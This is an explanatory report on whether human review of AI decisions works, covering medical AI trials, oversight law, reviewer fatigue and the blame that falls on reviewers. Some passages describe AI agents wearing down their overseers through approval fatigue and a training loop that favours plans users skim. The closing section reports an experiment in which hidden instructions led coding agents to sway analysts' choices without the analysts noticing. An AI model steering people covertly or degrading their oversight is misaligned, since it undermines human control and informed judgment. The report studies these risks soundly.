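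London concludes that where people know little about underlying causes, accuracy should come before explanation. As Buijsman summarises the argument, a less accurate system leaves more patients undiagnosed or sends more for needless tests. Doctors often can't fully explain their own judgments either, so London sees no reason to hold a model to a higher standard.

A high test score is not enough, however. Buijsman describes a similar view held by Durán and Jongsma, who would reject a model that rates criminality from photographs of faces even if it tested well, because experts know that faces don't reliably indicate criminality. London also wants the test to match the decision. In one case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. This was correct, but only because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital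 could use the model to predict deaths under its usual care, but not to decide who can safely go home.

Review can also make a good model's results worse. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and a reviewer corrects 20 of them, a catch rate of 40%. If she also wrongly changes 3% of the 950 right outputs (her false override rate), she adds about 28 errors, more than she removes. To reduce the total, she needs a false override rate below 2.1% (20 ÷ 950). If the model gets only 10 cases wrong and her catch rate stays the same, the limit falls to 0.4% (4 ÷ 990). This treats all errors as equally bad, though, and a hospital might accept 28 unnecessary appointments to find 20 missed cancers.

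Paying reviewers to check carefully also becomes harder. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations at the Wharton School, points out that reviewers have less reason to look closely when they rarely find a mistake. Alex Moehring of Purdue University suggests automating cases where the model is confident and giving people the harder ones.

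### An eye test that needs no doctor

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, so for many patients the alternative to the model is no test. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* mentions a randomised trial in which an autonomous test raised the share of young people completing screening to 100%.

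To use IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic take four photographs of the patient's retinas. One algorithm checks the quality of the photographs and prompts the operator to retake them or widen the pupils with drops when needed. Another combines the results of separate detectors, mostly neural networks, for signs of disease such as small bleeds and fatty deposits. IDx-DR is only partly opaque, because people know what each detector is built to find but not exactly how it finds it.

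The system decides whether a patient aged 22 or over, with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, has more than mild disease. Patients who do must see an eye specialist, who decides on treatment. The usual advice for the others is another check in a year.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. Expert photographers also took wider, more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist centre graded those images. Complete results were available for 819 people.

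| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| System detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| System did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the system's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detected) was 87.2%, above the 85% target the researchers had set in advance. Its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared) was 90.7%, above the advance target of 82.5%. The margin of error for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be below the target, but the system found all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease.

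In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those studies had different patients, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. IDx, the system's maker, also employed at least one of the trial's authors. Still, a family doctor with no training in reading retinal images would be unlikely to improve on the system's results.

Because its task is narrow, the system can miss other diseases. It did not flag six people who had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them may have had glaucoma, which an eye specialist might have noticed.

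The maker has also taken on contractual liability in place of the clinicians who use the system, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Otherwise a family doctor could be liable for a diagnosis that she neither made nor had the training to check.

### Skin cancer checks in England

A larger test of the idea began in autumn 2026, when the National Health Service (NHS) in South East England started a three-year rollout of DERM across all 18 of the region's hospital trusts. DERM assesses photographs of skin lesions from patients whom a family doctor has referred with suspected cancer, and it can discharge them without a dermatologist seeing the case. Twenty-five trusts in England already used it, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026).

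The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, describes how DERM and doctors divide the work. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice on what to watch for. If it labels the lesion cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. When a lesion has features of several types, DERM labels it as the most serious of them.

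DERM's developer, Skin Analytics, reports that the system finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. At that rate, about one in 200 patients it clears has skin cancer.

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports on DERM's first 1,230 lesions at a hospital in north-west England where dermatologists still checked every proposed discharge. Among biopsied lesions, DERM's sensitivity was 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for the dermatologists' leading diagnosis. This comparison is a little unfair to the dermatologists, who had been suspicious enough to order the biopsies.

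Dermatologists reviewed 311 cases in which DERM had suggested a diagnosis. They called in 80 patients, took biopsies from 35 and found four cancers that DERM had labelled benign. None was a melanoma, the deadliest type. The researchers conclude that ending human review may be premature. DERM may have missed more cancers, because patients whom both it and the reviewer cleared had no biopsy.

Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends partly on its price. NICE lists £17 for a second reading by the company's dermatologist, so checking 311 cases would cost £5,287, or about £1,320 for each cancer found, not counting appointments and biopsies. Many people would think that cheap, but the dermatologists could also use the time for other work, such as seeing patients with painful skin diseases who are waiting for appointments.

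### What takes the reviewer's place

Supporters of autonomous use want other safeguards in place of the reviewer:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in the population served | Measure errors among the people whom the model will assess | IDx-DR's trial in primary care |
| Bounded task | Keep the model to decisions that the trial covered | DERM is for adults only |
| Monitoring for drift | Notice when performance falls after launch | NICE wants regular checks on DERM |
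| Audits of random samples | Find errors that nobody has reported | Utah's plan for prescription renewals |
| Liability | Compensate people and give the provider a motive to prevent errors | IDx-DR's maker accepts liability |
| Right of appeal | Let people correct facts and contest the result | A refused borrower asks a person to reconsider |

Utah is trying to replace case-by-case review with audits in stages. A system from the AI company Doctronic handles prescription renewals for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its professional conduct laws against the company if it keeps to a contract with safety conditions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner must authorise every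 request in the first phase, so the system is still advisory.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. Doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. When they asked for more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The doctors worked for Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent review. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after its launch, called for its immediate suspension.

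In the second phase, Doctronic will check 10% of cases. Those checks can measure how often the system is wrong, but they protect few individual patients. If the system makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of renewals, an audit of 1,000 renewals has a 37% chance of finding no serious mistakes (0.999^1000).

A right of appeal would not help a patient whose cancer the model missed, since he has no reason to contest good news.

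### Changing conditions and small groups

A model can do well in a trial and worse afterwards. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, ten percentage points higher than IDx-DR had in the clinics. Part of the difference came from photographs taken by less experienced staff, and part from a stricter standard, because the experts in the trial could see more of the retina than the system could. *From ABCD to AI* describes a similar drop for skin cancer apps, whose claimed sensitivity may be 95% but often struggles to reach 80% when members of the public use them.

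Supporters reply that these are reasons to test models where they will be used, and to test them again when something changes. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a new study that IDx-DR's maker ran at eight primary care sites when it adapted the system to a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye. DERM's algorithm does not update itself, although a hospital's patients or cameras may change.

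Monitoring a model is harder when no one reviews each case. A biopsy shows whether a suspected cancer was real, but patients whom DERM discharges don't get one. Another hospital may find a missed cancer months later. To measure such errors sooner, someone has to re-examine a random sample of discharged patients, so even autonomous use needs some human review.

A model can also perform well on average but poorly for a small group. Buijsman describes the philosopher Maya Krishnan's reply that an organisation can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, without explaining the model. This works only if each group is large enough. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on IDx-DR's accuracy, but only 12 of their 819 patients were Asian.

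The problem is worse for DERM, because Black and Asian patients account for 0.5% of skin cancers diagnosed in the UK, according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*. A trial with 1,000 cancers would include about five from these patients. Even if the model found all five, its true sensitivity for them could be as low as 55% (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* therefore calls for a health professional to review cases involving black or brown skin while researchers gather more evidence. Skin Analytics says its platform can automatically send these patients, about 2–4% of the total, to a clinician.

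### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Doctors can compare a model's diagnosis with a biopsy or an expert grading. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In child protection, people may disagree about whether a family needed a visit even when they know everything that happened afterwards.

A trial can sometimes measure results without anyone having to judge each case. Grimon and Mills counted children's hospital admissions for injuries, so they did not have to decide which visits had been right. People still have to agree that fewer injuries are the result they want, and that the trial has not left out other harms, such as distress to families. Where they cannot agree, London's comparison with medicine gives little support for letting a model decide.

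Michigan's fraud software is a weaker objection to this view than it may seem, because the software would probably have failed a proper test. If the agency had investigated a few hundred findings before relying on the software, it would probably have discovered the problem with averaging wages.

Even an accurate decision may leave someone without the reasons they are owed. Buijsman collects arguments that people need reasons in order to defend their interests and make their own choices. London replies that human explanations are often rationalisations after the fact, so models should not be compared with an ideal decision-maker. That is a fair point about doctors' hunches, but a loan officer who gives a false reason has also wronged the applicant.

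Buijsman also objects that an opaque model may be harder to improve. When people contest decisions, an institution can learn what went wrong and correct its process, but statistics on the model's errors may not show what to change. However, a provider can retrain the model and test it again without knowing what caused the errors, much as a drug company can try another compound. This may improve later decisions, but it does not help the person contesting the present one.

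The lack of reasons matters less when a human examination follows. If IDx-DR refers a patient by mistake, she loses some time, but a specialist then examines her eyes. A loan applicant refused by mistake gets a fresh assessment only if he appeals and the person hearing the appeal can do more than repeat the score.

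## The case that human review shields institutions from blame

A bank that makes a loan officer sign every refusal can blame her when one turns out to be wrong, since she could have overridden the model's score. It can blame her even if she had 300 files to review that day and no way to understand how the model worked. Critics argue that human review can therefore be worse than a weak safeguard, because the promise of review helps institutions adopt systems they could not otherwise justify, and their staff take the blame when those systems fail.

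Green (2021) gives the most detailed version of this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, but they rarely cite evidence that people can.

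Green thinks all three approaches fail. In courts and child protection, officials usually already make the final decision, so a ban on purely automated decisions changes nothing. Elsewhere, an agency may try to avoid the ban by having an employee click "approve", although UK and EU law have tests meant to catch this.

Freedom to disagree helps only if people disagree in the right cases. Green cites studies of American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. Detaining more people may not have been a mistake, since some of those defendants might have committed crimes if released. But judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend.

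None of the policies defines "meaningful" involvement. They suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information, but Green reads the experimental evidence as showing that explanations and training do not reliably get reviewers to do so.

### How the promise of review justifies a system

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, the commercial risk score, when sentencing. It required a list of warnings to accompany the score and said judges could use the score to inform a sentence but not to determine it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

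Green objects that courts have no reason to use a score unless it is allowed to change some sentences, in which case its accuracy matters and a judge's discretion does nothing to improve it. This is slightly unfair to the court, since a score could tip a close case without settling every case. But Green is right that the court worried about the tool's quality and responded by relying on the judge.

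A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how blame can fall on individual officers. Police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so an investigator would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green accepts that the detective could have investigated more thoroughly, but the detective had not chosen the system.

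Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They argue that the law can encourage such claims. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn, did not cover systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to say that a human was involved without explaining what that person did.

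### Green's conditions for using an algorithm

Green does not want governments to remove reviewers and let algorithms run alone. He wants an agency to justify the whole arrangement before it starts, in roughly four steps:

1. **Rule out unacceptable uses.** Green thinks that some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be wrong however accurate the system was.
2. **Ask whether the decision suits an algorithm.** If an algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, it may do most or all of the work. If it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide without it. In mixed cases people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.
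3. **Test the planned oversight.** The agency runs experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It must show that the algorithm improves their decisions and that they can oversee it as planned. It also needs a plan for checking this after launch, for example by comparing overrides across racial groups.
4. **Publish the case and get approval.** The public or an elected body must agree before the agency uses the system. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

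In the third step, Green would reverse the burden of proof and presume that oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. His proposal is for governments, but a bank could run the same test by giving its loan officers 200 old applications, some with planted mistakes, and comparing their decisions with and without the model's score.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control, and so protect the system's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, although that part protects the human rather than the machine. People can end up in this role without anyone intending it.

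One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room did not directly display some important water levels, so operators had to infer them from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the remaining backup pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

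Two weeks later, a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. But managers had known about the blocked pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

The operators did make the accident worse, so the blame was partly justified. It also didn't fully protect the institution, since the commission criticised the plant's management and recommended better control rooms, and the accident changed the American nuclear industry. Elish argues that the operators' share of the blame was much larger than their share of the control. A loan officer using an opaque model is in a similar position, because she has to answer for a score whose causes she can't see.

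### Eight-hour shifts, targets and missing authority

The EDPS lists common assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed and illustrates each with a case. Several of these assumptions concern conditions that only the institution can change.

| Flawed assumption | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are free to override the system | Profiling of job seekers in Poland, 2014–2019 | Some managers discouraged or banned overrides |
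| Staff are trying to prevent harm | Robodebt, Australia's automated recovery of welfare debts | Targets rewarded the number of debt notices, and many employees issued them without proper review |
| Staff are ready to take over | Uber's self-driving car, which killed a pedestrian in 2018 | The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone |
| Staff will make up for a weak system | IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments | The provider relied on doctors to catch bad advice, but many lacked the time or knowledge |

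In 2017 police in Durham, England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the tool. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades according to schools' past results. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements. The exam case concerns expert advice on a system's design, so it is weak evidence of how well people review individual decisions, but it shows an institution gaining the appearance of scrutiny without giving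 outside experts any authority.

The EDPS proposes a presumption of automation. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were autonomous and set up effective oversight. This is practical advice, not a reading of the law. At the bank, the officer's signature would no longer count as a safeguard by itself.

It is hard to tell when reliance is heavy enough to trigger the presumption. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show whether the officers had stopped thinking, because a perfect reviewer would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was right 95% of the time. To find out, an auditor has to look at what officers do when the system is wrong.

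### Why watching a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in industrial plants and aircraft, decades before opaque AI models. She explains that engineers automate the parts of a job that they can and leave the rest to the operator. That often means handling emergencies, which takes skill, while the machine now does the routine work that kept the operator in practice. She also cites experiments in which even motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

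Another irony is that a company installs a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. He can judge only whether they look acceptable, using judgment the company has already found inadequate. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". It is less hopeless for a loan officer who has information that the model lacks. If a person must check the details, Bainbridge argues, the machine should use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Rudin makes a similar case for readable models.

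Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent may repeatedly ask for permission while producing plans and records faster than anyone can read them. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. Early studies also suggest that relying on AI weakens people's skills.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they present as a risk and have not shown happening in a deployed agent. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and train it accordingly. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed plans more quickly, training will favour such plans, and users will then check even less. Studies of chatbots that flatter their users make this plausible.

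They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a multi-step plan.

### Checking work that the machine was meant to save

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) call human review "conceptually incoherent" for many uses of general-purpose AI, meaning models that attempt almost any task someone describes in words. An officer reviewing a risk score can add facts the model lacked without redoing its calculation. But suppose a model summarises ten witness statements for a sergeant. Her approval means little unless she reads all ten to check that nothing important was omitted, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

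Checking a text can be much quicker than writing it, so "incoherent" is too strong. If the summary links each claim to a passage in a statement, the sergeant can quickly check whether the model invented anything. Omissions are harder to catch. Reading every statement in a sample of cases would show how common they are but, like Utah's audits, would protect few people.

Relins and Birks also doubt that police can confine such models to low-stakes work. A supervisor may rely on a seemingly routine summary to decide whether a child is in danger. They want police forces to prefer narrow tools where possible and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is enough evidence of how these models perform on specific police tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence was sufficient and could later suspend a system.

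### Whether a weak check is better than none

Defenders of review reply that an unreliable check can still prevent some harm. Call screeners in Allegheny County overrode many of the false "mandatory" labels, and each override may have spared a family an unnecessary investigation. Green acknowledges this evidence but thinks most research points the other way.

The disagreement depends partly on what the institution would have done without the promise of review. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and a reviewer reduces this to 80. If the agency would have used the model anyway, the reviewer has prevented 20 errors. But if it would otherwise have kept an older process that made 60 errors, the promise of review has led to 20 more errors. Green's examples show officials defending systems by pointing to review, but not how many agencies would have rejected a system without that defense.

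Removing the reviewer does not by itself make an institution more careful. Michigan's unemployment agency let its software make fraud findings alone for almost two years, even though it had no reviewer to blame for them. The lack of a scapegoat makes little difference unless an institution expects outside consequences, such as lawsuits or a regulator's orders.

Green's own proposal could also protect institutions from blame. An agency might test its reviewers when they are fresh and have 20 files to read, then give them 300 a day and point to the test when something goes wrong. This is a good reason for an outside body to run the tests, or at least to check that they resemble the real job.

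The last reply is that institutions can improve review. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that reviewers develop their judgment through colleagues, developers and the people affected, so it is a mistake to leave each reviewer alone with a screen. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, including examples of the system failing in their training, and assigning a second reviewer to critical decisions. It also describes security-screening software that inserts fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in the output of AI agents in the same way, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training.

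Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a machine fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling screeners immediately that a threat was only a test should reduce that problem. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Green accepts that better design may help, but argues that even perfect review would not justify a system with an unjust purpose, and might make such a system harder to oppose.

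Planted errors would also make it harder for a bank to blame its staff unfairly. If the bank plants 50 wrong scores in a month and its officers catch 15, it knows they miss about 70% of such errors. If it then leaves their workload unchanged, it is responsible for many of the errors they miss afterwards.

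## When a recommendation becomes the decision

A bank can plant errors in scores to test how well its loan officers review them in general. But a refused applicant wants to know whether a person decided his particular case, because his legal rights can depend on it. If the loan officer only passed on the model's score, the bank used the model autonomously, even if its procedures call the model advisory.

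Several laws distinguish advice from decisions, but they draw the line in different places. All of them are hard to apply, partly because the officer may not know how much the model influenced her.

### A credit score that counted as the decision

The main EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply where an automated decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

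In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank therefore could not escape the article by having an employee click once on each refusal, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

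The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what had gone into the score, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had not decided anything, because lenders make the decisions.

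The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it didn't have, while SCHUFA, which did have it, would owe her nothing under Article 22.

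The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by splitting a decision between two companies, but it sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". If a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its officers may be deferring to the score, or they may have found heavy debts in most of those files and would have refused the applicants anyway. The same score could also count as a decision at one bank and as advice at another, and the agency that produced it may not know which.

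In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the situations in which organisations may use automated decisions and make clear that the contract exception applies even if a person could have taken the decision. Under the present wording, a bank with many loan officers has trouble arguing that automation is necessary. The AI half of the package became law in July 2026 without changing Article 22, while the data half has moved more slowly. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it would not settle when advice becomes a decision.

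### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has already loosened its version. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, without retroactive effect. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls the new arrangement "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

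Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament put the same words into the law for police and other law enforcement bodies, in a part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). The ICO proposed criteria for the general test in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), a reviewer should:

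- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should check the recommendation for every person before the organisation applies the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement.

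These criteria are hard to meet for a loan officer who studies one file in three and accepts the score for the rest. If she has 300 files, about 200 of the decisions are automated, even though her name is on all of them.

If "understand the system's logic" in the training criterion means tracing how a model gets from input to output, no reviewer of an opaque model could be meaningfully involved, and every decision that relied on such a model would count as automated. The ICO probably means something weaker, such as knowing what the model predicts, which data it uses and where it tends to fail. But it warns that profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, is often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge fully, and says organisations must consider how much a decision relies on the profiling.

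In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. That review is straightforward because the manager can read the arrival times and ask the employee why he was late. If an opaque model had instead rated the same employee a "high attrition risk", the manager would have much less to review.

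If a review passes the test because the reviewer has real discretion to change the outcome, the decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions, as Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains. Article 22C lets an applicant refused by software demand information, give his side, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result, but it doesn't cover an applicant refused by an officer. This gives the bank a reason to overstate what its officers do, and an applicant whose case an officer glanced at for 20 seconds may end up with fewer rights than one whose case no one looked at.

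The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The criteria are provisional. The ICO's consultation ran until 29 May 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected final guidance that summer, but the ICO's page still presents the text as a draft. The ICO is keeping the previous version available until the new one is final (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

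Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in a report of 14 September 2026, finding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to form a judgment that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgment in the time available. The committee's recommendations, which include a risk-based AI bill and prior approval for high-risk systems, do not bind the government.

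That kind of independence is a higher standard than the ICO's. An officer could have authority, training and the whole file, and the score she saw first could still influence how she reads it.

### Influence, review and inquiry in other laws

The EU's AI Act uses influence to decide which systems need strict regulation. It lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and treats systems for those uses as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must do one of a few limited jobs:

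| Permitted job | Example at a bank |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Software sorts an applicant's documents by type |
| Improving work that a person has already finished | Software tidies the wording of a letter the officer has written |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result | Software notices that an officer has become stricter since March |
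| Preparing for an assessment | Software translates a foreign payslip |

The exemption from high-risk status never covers a system that profiles people. A network that scores an applicant from his payment history is profiling him, so it remains high-risk even if an officer decides every case. This rule sensibly avoids arguments about how carefully the officer reviewed each case. However, the provider is the first to judge whether its own system qualifies for the exemption, and it must document its reasons. "Preparatory" work can also influence a decision more than the label suggests.

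In 2016, the US Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device rules. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on it. A program that warns about a drug dose might meet this condition by showing the patient's kidney results and the guideline it applied. A neural network that reports a 78% risk of sepsis without showing a basis the doctor can examine would have difficulty meeting it.

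The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 but could not change the condition, which is in the statute. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so IDx-DR and DERM would count as devices even if they only advised. A product that fails the test can still be legal, but its maker may have to show the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. Opaque models therefore face extra scrutiny even when doctors are free to ignore their advice. The test's weakness is that it requires only that a doctor be able to review the basis for the advice, and a doctor with eight minutes per patient may not do so.

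English public law has a much older rule that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock stated it in a judgment of the House of Lords, then the highest court, reported in 1977. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, had dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools. The education minister said the council was behaving unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the plan, but the Lords ruled against him.

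A benefits official who stops a payment because of a fraud score could breach this duty if she never asked what the score measured, how often it was wrong, or what the claimant had to say. She does not need to understand the model's weights to ask these questions. The duty is fairly weak, because courts generally intervene only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiries sufficient. It also applies to public bodies, not banks. Still, it has an advantage over the tests of involvement, because a court can examine what the official tried to find out without guessing how independently she was thinking.

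### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Experiments can help show whether people remain independent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. All had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tests whether one thing causes another.

Each analyst had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend or end a farm advisory service. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3–4%. The analysts had data on farms that had joined voluntarily, so they had to work out how much of any difference came from the service and how much from the kind of farm that joined. Each submitted an estimate, a margin of error and a recommendation.

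Along the way they faced choices with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
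| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

For each choice, a coin flip determined which option an analyst's agent would favour. The researchers put this preference into hidden instructions. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the instructions also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data and to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

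This design tests whether the agent influences people's choices. Records of agreement cannot show this, because a person and an agent may agree after noticing the same good reason. A coin flip is unrelated to such reasons, so any tendency for choices to follow it must come from the agent's influence.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time across the four analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts picked an option 72 percentage points more often when their agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

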